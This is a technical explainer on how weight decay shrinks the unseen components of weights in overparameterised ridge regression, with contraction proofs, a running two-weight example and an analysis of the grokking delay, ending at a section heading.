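# How weight decay shrinks parameter norms, and when that makes overparameterised regression generalise

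## Regression with more weights than data, and what weight decay does to it

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with the weights chosen by training. Weight decay multiplies each weight by a number just under one at every training step, so any weight that the data do not constrain shrinks towards zero. Statisticians have used a close relative of it since 1970, and the common deep learning libraries offer it as an option. Its effect is easiest to follow in an overparameterised model, which has more weights than training examples. Such a model can fit its training examples perfectly and still predict badly on new ones. With weight decay, its predictions on new examples sometimes improve long after it has fit the training examples.

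### The model and its two errors

A fixed function φ, called the feature map, turns each input x into a list of m numbers, the features of x. These features can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x. The model's prediction is the weighted sum φ(x)·θ = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₘφₘ(x), where θ is the vector of m weights, and training changes only θ. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) use this set-up in *To Grok Grokking*. One of their cases is a two-layer neural network whose hidden layer keeps its random initial values while the output weights are trained. This network is nonlinear in x but linear in θ, which is the only property the mathematics relies on.

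The feature vectors of the n training examples form the rows of an n × m matrix Φ, and their labels form a vector y. The model's predictions on the training set are Φθ. The training error is the average squared difference between predictions and labels, ‖Φθ − y‖²/n. The test error, which some papers call the population error, is the expected squared difference on a new input drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs.

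Suppose the labels carry no noise and some weight vector θ* reproduces the true function exactly. The usual name for this case is a realisable target. Both errors then take the same form:

training error = (θ − θ*)ᵀ G (θ − θ*)

test error = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*)

Here Σ, the population covariance of the features, is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the input distribution, and G = ΦᵀΦ/n is the same average over the n training inputs. The difference between fitting well and predicting well therefore comes from the gap between G and Σ. This gap is large when m is larger than n, because G has rank at most n and so is zero along at least m − n directions.

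### Seen and unseen directions

If a direction v in weight space is perpendicular to every training feature vector, then Φv = 0, so the weights θ + v make the same training predictions as θ. We call v an unseen direction. The unseen directions make up the null space of Φ, and the seen directions, which the training feature vectors span, make up its row space. Every weight vector θ is the sum of a seen part and an unseen part. These parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to ‖θ‖².

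The smallest case is a model with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and a single training example with features (1, 0) and target y. The model predicts θ₁ on that example, whatever the value of θ₂. If θ₁ is plotted horizontally and θ₂ vertically, the weights with zero training error form the vertical line θ₁ = y. The horizontal direction is the seen one, and the vertical direction is the unseen one. But a new input with features (1, 2) gets the prediction θ₁ + 2θ₂, so each unit moved up the line raises that prediction by 2.

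Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, used the same picture in higher dimensions. They called the span of the training inputs the "pattern subspace" and described the exact fits as a valley in the error surface, at right angles to that subspace. They pointed out that the training set contains no information for choosing between points on the valley floor.

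A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that a model will generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) note in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that if Φ has rank n, the equation Φθ = y has a solution for any labels, even random ones, and infinitely many solutions if m exceeds n. They also rule out ranking these solutions by the flatness of the loss, a popular approach, because in a linear model the loss has the same curvature at every exact fit.

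Some unseen directions cannot affect test error. If two features are equal on every possible input, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount changes no predictions. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) separates these dead directions, the null space of Σ, from the directions that leave training predictions unchanged but change predictions on new inputs, and so can affect test error.

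### The update, term by term

Gradient descent computes the slope of a loss with respect to each weight and takes a small step downhill. With weight decay, the loss is

(1/2n)‖Φθ − y‖² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first part is half the training error (the half cancels a factor of 2 in the derivative). The second part is a penalty on long weight vectors, and λ sets its strength. A step of size η, the learning rate, gives the update

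θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − (η/n)Φᵀ(Φθ − y)

In the correction (η/n)Φᵀ(Φθ − y), the term Φθ − y is the list of n training errors. Multiplying by Φᵀ scales each example's feature vector by that example's error and adds up the results. The factor η/n turns the sum into an average and sets how far to move. The correction is therefore a combination of training feature vectors, so it lies in the seen directions and cannot move the weights along an unseen one, however large the training errors are.

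The first term is the decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, in both seen and unseen directions, regardless of the labels. Nothing else changes θ in the unseen directions, so if λ is zero, the unseen part of θ stays at its random initial value.

The update can be described either as adding a penalty to the loss or as multiplying the weights by a shrinking factor. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that the two are equivalent for plain gradient descent, including the stochastic kind, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. Their decay parameter is the fraction of each weight removed per step. Here that fraction is ηλ, so halving the learning rate with λ fixed also halves the decay per step. The two descriptions give different updates with Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients.

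### A model with two weights

The two-weight case above, with numbers filled in, will serve as the running example.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights and examples | m = 2, n = 1 |
| Training features Φ | (1, 0) |
| Training label y | 0 |
| G | 1 in the top left corner, 0 elsewhere |
| Σ | the identity matrix |
| Starting weights | (3, 4) |
| Learning rate η | 0.1 |
| Decay strength λ | 0.01 |

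The label is 0 because, in this first case, the true function is zero everywhere. This zero target, which the literature calls the zero teacher, isolates what happens to the starting weights, because there is nothing to learn except to get rid of them. The test features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, so Σ is the identity and the test error is the squared distance from θ to θ*, here θ₁² + θ₂². The training error is θ₁².

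At the start, the training error is 9 and the test error is 25. In the first step, the prediction for the single example is off by 3, so the correction is 0.1 × 3 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0). The decay factor, 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, shrinks the weights from (3, 4) to (2.997, 3.996), and subtracting the correction gives (2.697, 3.996). The first weight has shrunk by about a tenth and the second by a thousandth. Training error falls to 7.27, but test error falls only to 23.24, of which the second weight contributes 15.97.

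### From ridge regression to grokking

Arthur Hoerl suggested this penalty in 1962, before it was used in neural networks, and Hoerl and Kennard developed it in *Ridge Regression* (1970). Their method adds a small positive number k to each diagonal entry of the matrix ΦᵀΦ before solving the least-squares equations. When k = nλ, the result is the ridge solution θ_λ, the weight vector that minimises the penalised loss above.

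Hoerl and Kennard assumed at least as many examples as weights and a feature matrix Φ of full rank, so their problem had no unseen directions. They were concerned instead with features that nearly duplicate one another, which make some eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ tiny. The expected squared distance between the least-squares estimate and the true weights is the noise variance times the sum of 1/eigenvalue over the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, so a single tiny eigenvalue can make it very large. Adding k to each eigenvalue reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it towards zero. Hoerl and Kennard proved that there is always some k above zero that gives a smaller expected squared distance than k = 0.

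Penalties of this kind came into neural networks in the late 1980s. Hanson and Pratt (1988), in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, credit David Rumelhart with the idea of adding penalty terms to the usual error to get simpler networks. Three years later, Krogh and Hertz gave the argument that matters most for overparameterised models, by analysing continuous-time training of a linear network on a realisable target. The data pull the weights towards the right value only along directions that the training inputs span, while the component of the initial weights outside those directions decays as e^(−λt). With an infinitesimally small decay, training therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Krogh and Hertz write that weight decay suppresses "irrelevant components of the weight vector". They also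 argued that a decay of the right size stops the model from fitting some of the noise in the labels.

Krogh and Hertz also remark that the shortest solution is the best one on average, without saying what the average is over. The remark holds if the unseen part of the true weight vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, because zero is then the best guess for it. For networks with hidden layers, they write that nobody can prove in general that the shortest solution is the best choice, though Ockham would probably have picked it. They tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task of turning English spelling into phonemes, with a network of about 8,400 weights. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 test words, but it lowered the share of wrong phonemes by less.

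In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a delay between fitting the training data and generalising, which the earlier work had not studied. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as modular addition. On division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They called this late jump grokking.

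The run behind that curve used Adam with no weight decay, although people often cite it as a demonstration of weight decay. According to the appendix, this was done to show how late generalisation can begin. In a separate experiment in the same paper, which named grokking, Power and colleagues compared optimisers and forms of regularisation on multiplying permutations of five objects, under a fixed budget of steps. Weight decay helped most, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. The paper therefore links weight decay to better generalisation, but does not establish what caused the delay in the curve.

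Xu and colleagues later proved that ridge regression itself can show the delay, and that a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a small classification model in which the delay occurs without weight decay, and too much weight decay keeps test accuracy from ever reaching its target.

### Why should small weights predict well?

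Weight decay makes weights small almost automatically, but whether small weights make good predictions is a separate question. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) show, for a broad class of losses, that training with a very small λ first fits the data and then, at times of order 1/λ, drifts along the set of exact fits towards weight vectors with smaller norms. They note that this is a result about optimisation and does not by itself imply lower test error. They connect it to grokking by observing that lower norms often go with better generalisation.

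A smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm exact fit on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with a weight norm of about 220. When they first ran the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. They concluded that minimum norm is "not predictive of generalization performance". This is not quite a fair test of weight decay, because the two fits use different features and the norm depends on the features' scale. Doubling every feature, for example, lets weights half as large give the same predictions. The result shows that the norm can't be used to compare different models, but it leaves open whether a smaller norm is better among the exact fits of a single model, which is the only choice weight decay makes.

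Weight decay can also make the two-weight model generalise worse. With the zero target, small weights are right by construction. Suppose instead that the true weights are (0, 4). The only training example has a second feature of 0, so its label is still 0, and training follows exactly the same path from (3, 4). After 40 steps the test error is only about 0.03. But weight decay keeps shrinking the second weight, which started at its correct value of 4, and the test error climbs towards 16.

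## The contraction argument: why the weights shrink by a constant factor per step

Weight decay moved the second weight of the two-weight model from 4 towards 0 by a factor of 0.999 per step, whether its correct value was 0 or 4. With more weights and arbitrary features, the unseen directions no longer line up with individual weights, so the factor is harder to spot in any one of them. It still governs the length of the whole weight vector. For the zero target, and a learning rate that is not too large,

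‖θ_t‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^t ‖θ_0‖

where θ_t is the weight vector after t steps. An update like this is a contraction: every step reduces the distance to a fixed point, here the origin, by at least a constant factor.

One short proof uses eigenvalues and gives the exact condition on the learning rate. A second short proof multiplies out the squared length, which shows the one place where the argument relies on the labels being zero.

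### Proof by eigenvalues

When y = 0, the update is multiplication by a fixed matrix:

θ_{t+1} = Mθ_t, where M = I − η(G + λI)

and I is the identity matrix. Because G is symmetric, it has m perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that G stretches without turning. The stretch factors are its eigenvalues. None of them is negative, since vᵀGv is the mean squared training prediction of the weight vector v. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, one step multiplies the component of θ by 1 − η(h + λ).

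The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the squared length of θ is the sum of its squared components. One step therefore cannot multiply the length by more than the largest value of |1 − η(h + λ)|. The expression inside the bars falls as h grows, so its largest absolute value occurs at one end of the range. At h = 0, which always occurs in an overparameterised model, it is 1 − ηλ. At the largest eigenvalue, λ_max(G), it can be negative, and it does no harm as long as it stays above −(1 − ηλ). That condition rearranges to

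η ≤ 2/(λ_max(G) + 2λ)

Under this condition, every step multiplies the length by at most 1 − ηλ, so repeating this for t steps gives the bound. No better bound holds for all starting weights, because each step multiplies the length of a vector that lies entirely in the unseen directions by exactly 1 − ηλ.

In the lecture slides *Gradient methods for unconstrained problems*, Chen (2019) gives this proof for quadratic losses in general and picks the learning rate that makes the factors for the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian equal in size. For the ridge loss, that learning rate is 2/(λ_max(G) + 2λ). So the largest learning rate the bound allows is also the constant learning rate with the fastest guaranteed shrinkage.

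In the two-weight model, λ_max(G) = 1 and λ = 0.01, so the limit on η is 2/1.02, or about 1.961. At η = 1.97, one step takes (3, 4) to (−2.969, 3.921), which has length 4.92, above the bound of 4.90. The first weight overshoots zero and lands almost as far away on the other side, so it shrinks more slowly than the second. Training still converges at this step size. Kim gives an exact stability condition for gradient descent with momentum, which without momentum becomes η < 2/(λ_max(G) + λ), or 1.980 here. Above that, the first weight grows in magnitude at every step.

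This proof needs weight decay. Without it, the factor at h = 0 is exactly 1, so nothing contracts in the unseen directions. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, make the same point using strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. A least-squares loss is strongly convex only if different weight vectors always give different training predictions, which is impossible when m exceeds n. Adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to any convex loss makes it strongly convex, with curvature of at least λ in every direction.

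The rule also extends beyond quadratic losses. According to *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent* (2024), if the curvature of a loss always lies between two positive bounds, the tight contraction factor is the larger of 1 − η × (lower bound) and η × (upper bound) − 1. Setting the bounds to λ and λ_max(G) + λ recovers the ridge case.

### Proof by expanding the squared length

Xu and colleagues prove the same bound without eigenvalues. Let g be the gradient of the unpenalised loss, (1/n)Φᵀ(Φθ − y), which is Gθ when the labels are zero. A step replaces θ by (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg. Multiplying out the squared length gives

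‖θ_{t+1}‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖θ_t‖² − 2η(1 − ηλ)⟨g, θ_t⟩ + η²‖g‖²

where ⟨g, θ_t⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. The first term on the right is the bound itself, squared. What remains is to show that the other two terms add up to zero or less.

With zero labels, the inner product is θᵀGθ = ‖Φθ‖²/n, the mean squared prediction on the training set. Call it p. The gradient g is an average of training feature vectors, each multiplied by the model's prediction on that example. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ‖g‖² ≤ Lp, where L is the mean squared length of the training feature vectors. The two leftover terms are therefore at most

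ηp[ηL − 2(1 − ηλ)]

The bracket is zero or negative exactly when η ≤ 2/(L + 2λ), and this completes the proof.

In the first step of the running example, the weights start at (3, 4), so their squared norm is 25 and the decay term is 0.998 × 25 = 24.95. The inner-product term subtracts 1.80 and the squared gradient adds 0.09, which leaves 23.24. Weight decay accounts for only 0.05 of the total decrease of 1.76, and the rest comes from the data.

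The condition η ≤ 2/(L + 2λ) is stricter than the eigenvalue condition because L is the sum of all the eigenvalues of G, while λ_max(G) is only the largest. L equals λ_max(G) if G has a single non-zero eigenvalue, as in the two-weight model. L can be up to n times λ_max(G), and reaches that limit when the n training feature vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

Xu and colleagues' main ridge experiments come close to this extreme. They use n = 100 examples and m = 1,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1/m, so L is about 1. A standard random-matrix estimate gives λ_max(G) near 0.017. The norm expansion therefore guarantees the bound for learning rates up to about 2, and the eigenvalue proof guarantees it up to about 114.

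The gap comes entirely from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Replacing it with the sharper inequality ‖g‖² = θᵀG²θ ≤ λ_max(G)p recovers the eigenvalue condition. The looser version has a practical advantage because L is an average of squared lengths. If no feature vector is longer than b, then L ≤ b² for every training set, so one can choose a safe learning rate before seeing any data.

### Where the argument needs zero labels

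Everything in the norm expansion rests on ⟨g, θ⟩ being the mean squared prediction. Because that can't be negative, the data term pulls the weights inward, in the same direction as the decay. With other labels, the inner product is the average over the training examples of

(prediction) × (prediction − label)

An example makes a negative contribution whenever its prediction lies between zero and its label. This is normal when a model has partly fitted the data, and fitting the data further then increases the weight norm.

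If the bound held for all labels, weights starting at θ_0 = 0 would stay there forever. But the first step moves them to (η/n)Φᵀy, so the norm grows unless Φᵀy = 0. For example, if the two-weight model has the label 2 instead of 0 and starts at (0, 0), the first weight becomes 0.2 after one step and 0.38 after two. The first increase comes from the ‖g‖² term, because the inner product is zero when the weights are zero. At the second step the prediction is 0.2 and the label is 2, so the inner product is 0.2 × (−1.8) = −0.36, and this term also increases the norm.

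One response is to keep the outward push as a separate term, as Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) do for transformers in *Grokking as Structural Inference*. They call an optimiser norm-contractive if each step removes a constant fraction d of a weight matrix's squared norm and then adds at most ρ of growth caused by the task. This definition covers several popular optimisers, but it only guarantees that the squared norm ends up near ρ/d or below, which is large when decay is weak. To get steady shrinkage after memorisation, Hidajat and colleagues treat the task gradient as negligible in that phase.

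### Contraction towards the ridge solution

For regression there is an exact repair: measure the distance from the ridge solution θ_λ instead of from the origin. The penalised loss has zero gradient at θ_λ, so

(G + λI)θ_λ = Φᵀy/n

Every eigenvalue of G + λI is at least λ, so this equation has exactly one solution. Substituting it into the update gives

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(G + λI)(θ_t − θ_λ)

and subtracting θ_λ from both sides leaves

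θ_{t+1} − θ_λ = M(θ_t − θ_λ)

This is the same matrix M as before, so the eigenvalue proof carries over word for word, with the same condition on the learning rate:

‖θ_t − θ_λ‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_λ‖

The labels no longer appear, so they can be noisy, or no weight vector may reproduce the function behind them. The zero target is the special case θ_λ = 0. The norm expansion also works, because its inner product becomes the mean squared difference between the model's training predictions and the ridge solution's, which again cannot be negative.

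Textbook theorems on strongly convex losses give the same kind of result, but the exponent can differ. Applied to ridge regression, Garrigos and Gower's theorem shrinks the squared distance by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, while the bound above shrinks it by (1 − ηλ)², about twice as fast. One of their two proofs reaches the faster rate, which they then relax to match the stated theorem. Calculating a delay from the stated theorem therefore overestimates it by a factor of two.

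θ no longer has to shrink to zero, but its unseen part does. Rearranging the equation for θ_λ gives θ_λ = Φᵀ(y − Φθ_λ)/(nλ), a combination of training feature vectors, so the ridge solution has no unseen part. Kim stresses that this is a property of the minimiser, not an extra assumption. The unseen part of θ_t is therefore exactly (1 − ηλ)^t times the unseen part of θ_0, for any labels and any learning rate. The seen part converges to θ_λ, usually much faster, for reasons the next section explains.

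When the label is 2, the two-weight model's ridge solution is (1.98, 0). The table shows two runs approaching this solution, again with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

| Steps | Length of θ, from (3, 4) | Distance to θ_λ, from (3, 4) | Length of θ, from (0, 0) | Distance to θ_λ, from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.13 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 4.60 | 3.98 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 4.13 | 3.62 | 1.98 | below 0.001 |
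| 693 | 2.81 | 2.00 | 1.98 | below 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 1.98 | below 0.001 |

The distance to θ_λ falls in both runs, but the norm of the weights rises in the run from (0, 0) and falls in the other. The run from (0, 0) converges much faster because it starts with no component to remove in directions the training data doesn't cover.

The ridge solution also lets us check an assumption used in some proofs about grokking. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) applies the norm expansion to general labels and controls the extra terms by assuming that, after memorisation, ‖g‖ ≤ cηλ‖θ‖ for some constant c below 1. In ridge regression, the gradient g equals −λθ_λ once the seen part has settled, so the assumption requires ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ cη‖θ‖. With η = 0.1, the weight vector must therefore be more than ten times as long as the ridge solution. That is plausible early in a run with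 large starting weights, but with non-zero labels and a learning rate of 1 or less, the assumption must eventually fail because θ converges to θ_λ.

The weights contract towards the ridge solution, not the true weights θ*. Krogh and Hertz tracked the distance to the true weights, and their equation contains a constant term that keeps this distance from reaching zero. Along a direction where G has eigenvalue h, the final weights miss a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the true component. If the true first weight is 2, the shortfall is 2 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.02, so the final weight is about 1.98. In an unseen direction, h is zero and the fraction is 1, so the true component is lost completely. This is why the model with true weights (0, 4) had a test error of 16.

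Kim attributes much of the confusion in analyses of grokking to mixing up three settings of the weights: the exact fit that training reaches first, the minimum-norm interpolator, and the weights that minimise test error. The contraction bound doesn't directly involve any of them.

When the target is realisable, the penalised loss at θ_λ can't exceed its value at θ*, where the training error is zero and only the penalty remains. Xu and colleagues use this to show that ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖, so training ends with a weight vector no longer than the true one, however large the starting weights.

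### From short weights to small test error

For the zero target, the test error is θᵀΣθ, which is at most λ_max(Σ)‖θ‖². Here λ_max(Σ) is the largest mean squared prediction, on new inputs, that any weight vector of length 1 can produce. Combining this with the norm bound gives

test error after t steps ≤ λ_max(Σ)(1 − ηλ)^{2t}‖θ_0‖²

In the two-weight model, λ_max(Σ) = 1, so the bound starts at 25, which is also the actual test error. After 693 steps the bound is 6.25 and the actual error is 4.0, all of it from the second weight.

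This bound does not depend on the number of training examples and would hold even with no training data. Weight decay alone shrinks every weight, and so every prediction, to zero, which is correct here because the target is zero. (The outputs of many neural networks also go to zero as their weights do.) The zero-target theorem therefore proves that the test error eventually falls, but it is not evidence that the model has learned anything from its examples.

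### Linear rates and half-lives

Optimisation researchers call shrinkage by a constant factor per step a linear rate, or linear convergence. The name is confusing because the error falls exponentially with the number of steps. Chen explains that it comes from plotting the error on a logarithmic axis against the number of steps on an ordinary one, where the error lies below a straight line. A Purdue University course page uses linear, geometric and exponential convergence as synonyms, and distinguishes them from arithmetic convergence, which plots as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

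Plots of grokking usually have a logarithmic step axis, on which a quantity that loses the same fraction at every step seems to barely change for a long time and then collapse. The unseen part still has about 90% of its starting length after 0.1/(ηλ) steps, 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps, and less than 0.01% after 10/(ηλ) steps, and these three points are equally spaced on that axis.

The half-life is the number of steps that it takes to halve the unseen part. Solving (1 − ηλ)^T = 1/2 gives T = ln 2/(−ln(1 − ηλ)). When ηλ is small, −ln(1 − ηλ) is close to ηλ, so

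half-life ≈ 0.693/(ηλ) steps

The running example has ηλ = 0.001, which gives a half-life of 693 steps. Squared quantities, such as the test-error bound, halve in half as many steps.

The half-life of the weights under decay alone depends only on the product ηλ. In their ridge experiments, Xu and colleagues use η = 1 and, by default, λ = 10⁻⁴, which gives a half-life of about 6,900 steps. For a network with fixed random hidden weights they use λ = 10⁻⁵, which gives about 69,000 steps. When they train every layer of a small network, they use λ = 0.1 but a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, so ηλ is again 10⁻⁵ and the half-life is the same.

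A larger learning rate shortens the half-life, but only up to the step-size limit. At η = 2/(λ_max(G) + 2λ), the half-life is about 0.35 × (λ_max(G)/λ + 2) steps. With the default settings of the ridge experiments, that is roughly 60 steps instead of 6,900, so much of the wait in those runs comes from a learning rate far below the limit. When λ is small compared with λ_max(G), halving λ still doubles the shortest half-life that a constant learning rate within the limit can achieve.

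## Why training error falls quickly while test error waits

The unseen part of the weights has a half-life of about 0.693/(ηλ) steps, and with the zero target the test error can't vanish until that part does. Training error can fall sooner because it depends only on the seen part, which fitting the data also shrinks, usually much faster than weight decay does.

### Two rates

In the eigenvalue proof for the zero target, each step multiplied the component of θ along an eigenvector of G by 1 − η(h + λ), with h = 0 in the unseen directions. In the seen directions h is positive, and the component that shrinks most slowly is the one with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, λ_min⁺(G). So after t steps

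length of the seen part ≤ (1 − ηλ_min⁺(G) − ηλ)^t × its starting length

length of the unseen part = (1 − ηλ)^t × its starting length

The bound on the seen part holds for learning rates up to 2/(λ_max(G) + λ_min⁺(G) + 2λ). At higher rates, the component with the largest eigenvalue can overshoot zero by so much that it becomes the slowest to shrink. For nonzero labels, the same two lines describe the distance from the ridge solution θ_λ.

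Shrinking the unseen part by a given factor therefore takes at least (λ_min⁺(G) + λ)/λ times as many steps as shrinking the seen part by the same factor. The test error lags far behind the training error if λ is much smaller than λ_min⁺(G), but the guaranteed lag mostly disappears if λ is larger.

The standard convergence bound for ridge regression is too weak to show that training error falls before test error. It uses the smallest eigenvalue of G + λI, which is λ whenever m exceeds n, because G then has zero eigenvalues. The bound on the training loss therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² per step, the same rate as the test error. In the two-weight model the bound is 25 × 0.999^(2t), which takes 3,911 steps to drop below 0.01, and by then the test error is also below 0.01.

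Xu and colleagues point out this problem in their appendix and solve it by dropping the unseen part, which has no effect on the training loss, before bounding anything. Within the seen directions, the smallest eigenvalue of G + λI is λ_min⁺(G) + λ, so the training loss falls at the faster rate.

### The two-weight model, timed

In the running example with the zero target, the only non-zero eigenvalue of G is 1, so each step multiplies the first weight by 0.899 and the second by 0.999. The table gives the training loss, which is half the training error, because Xu and colleagues use it for their thresholds.

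| Steps | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 16.8 |
| 29 | 0.0094 | 15.1 |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁸ | 13.1 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁸ | 2.16 |
| 3,000 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.040 |
| 3,688 | below 10⁻⁸ | just under 0.01 |

Training loss first drops below 0.01 at step 29, but test error takes until step 3,688, about 127 times as many steps. At step 29, test error is still 15.1, nearly all of it from the second weight.

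Changing λ moves the test error's crossing and hardly touches the training loss, until λ gets close to the eigenvalue of 1:

| λ | Training loss below 0.01 at step | Test error below 0.01 at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 29 | 36,887 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 3,688 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 368 |
| 1 | 14 | 36 |

The same thing happens with a target that isn't zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a model with two weights to add two numbers, using the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The training features are (1, 1), so both weights rise equally along the seen direction, while one rises as the other falls along the unseen direction. Within about 10 steps the weights reach roughly (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 6 for 1 + 3. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line of near-exact fits to roughly (1, 1), the weights that compute addition.

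The paper repeats the run with λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. Smaller values take longer to generalise but end at a lower loss. Both effects follow from the ridge solution, which for this example is 2/(2 + λ) times (1, 1) with the loss used here. It falls short of true addition by 9% at λ = 0.2 and by 0.5% at λ = 0.01. (That the shortest exact fit happens to be addition is a fact about this task, and other rules would not be so lucky.)

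### A lower bound on test error

Proving that the delay occurs requires both an upper bound on the training loss and a lower bound on the test error. The lower bound requires the unseen part to start out large. Xu and colleagues get this from random initialisation, drawing each starting weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν².

Such a distribution looks the same from every direction. Whatever the training data are, the starting weights therefore have an independent component of variance ν² along each of the unseen directions, and there are at least m − n of those. The squared length of the unseen part is on average at least (m − n)ν², and it rarely falls below half its average. Their theorem for the zero target, with η ≤ 2/(L + 2λ), then has these two bounds:

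training loss ≤ (L/2)(1 − ηλ_min⁺(G) − ηλ)^(2t) ‖θ_0‖²

test error ≥ λ_min(Σ)(1 − ηλ)^(2t) (m − n)ν²/2

Here L is again the mean squared length of the training feature vectors, and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance. The third part of the theorem is the norm bound proved earlier, which implies that the test error eventually goes to zero. The lower bound on test error holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(m−n)/32). This guarantees nothing when m − n is 22 or less, as in the two-weight model. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, the chance that the lower bound fails is at most about one in a trillion.

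The proof of the upper bound on training loss assumes a learning rate η < 1/(λ + λ_max(G)), which is stricter than the theorem's condition if λ_max(G) is more than half of L. The theorem's condition is still sufficient. If G has at least two non-zero eigenvalues, their sum L is at least λ_max(G) + λ_min⁺(G), so the theorem's condition keeps η within the limit for the seen directions. If G has only one, there is only one rate in those directions, and the bound holds with equality up to constants.

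The factor λ_min(Σ) can make the lower bound loose. It is the smallest mean squared prediction, on new inputs, that any weight vector of length 1 can produce. If two features are equal on every input, λ_min(Σ) is zero, so the lower bound is zero even though the test error may be large. More generally, λ_min(Σ) is very small when the feature map has a few directions that barely affect predictions. Once the seen part has gone, the test error is the unseen part measured with Σ, and this can be much larger than the bound.

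The lower bound is good when the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. If each feature has variance 1/m, as in the experiments below, λ_min(Σ) = 1/m. With n = 100, m = 1,000 and ν² = 1, the bound starts at about 0.45. The actual test error starts at about 1 and falls to about 0.9 times (1 − ηλ)^(2t) once the seen part is gone.

### From the zero target to any realisable target

For the general case Xu and colleagues measure the delay with two times. The time t1 is the last step at which the training loss is still at least ε. The time t2 is the first step at which the test error is at most c. They allow any c from ε upwards, so c can mark "still clearly bad" while ε marks "well fitted", and they call t2 − t1 the grokking time. Their main theorem bounds the two times for any realisable target:

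t1 ≤ ln(6b²‖θ_0‖²/ε) / (2ηλ_min⁺(G))

t2 ≥ ln( (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/λ_min(Σ)) + ‖θ*‖)²) ) / (4ηλ)

Here b is an upper bound on the length of any feature vector. The t2 bound has λ in its denominator, while the t1 bound does not depend on λ, so t2 − t1 grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The theorem also guarantees that the test error eventually falls below ε and stays there.

It needs several assumptions, each for a particular step of the proof. The constant δ is the allowed probability that the result fails.

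| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| No feature vector is longer than b, and η < 1/(λ + b²) | Gives a safe learning rate for every training set |
| m − n is at least of order log(1/δ) | Keeps the random starting lengths near their averages |
| m − n is at least of order ‖θ*‖²/ν² | Makes the starting weights longer than the true weights |
| m − n is at least of order c/(λ_min(Σ)ν²) | Makes the test error start above c |
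| λ is at most of order ε/‖θ*‖² and b√ε/‖θ*‖ | Lets the training loss get below ε |
| n is at least of order b⁴‖θ*‖⁴ log(1/δ)/ε² | Gives the low final test error |

The delay has its own bound on λ, but λ also needs a separate upper limit because, with a non-zero target, weight decay stops the model from fitting its data exactly. The proof splits the training loss into three terms. The first comes from the part of the starting weights that training hasn't yet corrected, and it shrinks at the fast squared rate. The second is a cross term proportional to λ, which also shrinks. The third is the training loss of the ridge solution, which is at most (λ/2)‖θ*‖² and does not shrink to zero during training. If λ is too large, this term alone can exceed ε, and there may be no time after which the data count as fitted. Requiring each term to be at most ε/3 gives the condition on λ.

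The t2 bound comes from the triangle inequality. The distance from θ_t to the true weights θ* is at least ‖θ_t‖ − ‖θ*‖, and ‖θ_t‖ is at least the length of the unseen part of θ_t. So as long as the unseen part is longer than ‖θ*‖ + √(c/λ_min(Σ)), the test error exceeds c. The bound is crude because it allows for the worst case, in which the decaying weights happen to pass close to the true weights as they shrink.

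The factor of 4 in the denominator is looser than necessary. Exact decay of a squared quantity would give 2. The 4 comes from replacing ln(1 − ηλ) with −2ηλ, although for small ηλ the logarithm is very nearly −ηλ. Xu and colleagues use a tighter factor in the version they compare with experiments.

### What lengthens the delay

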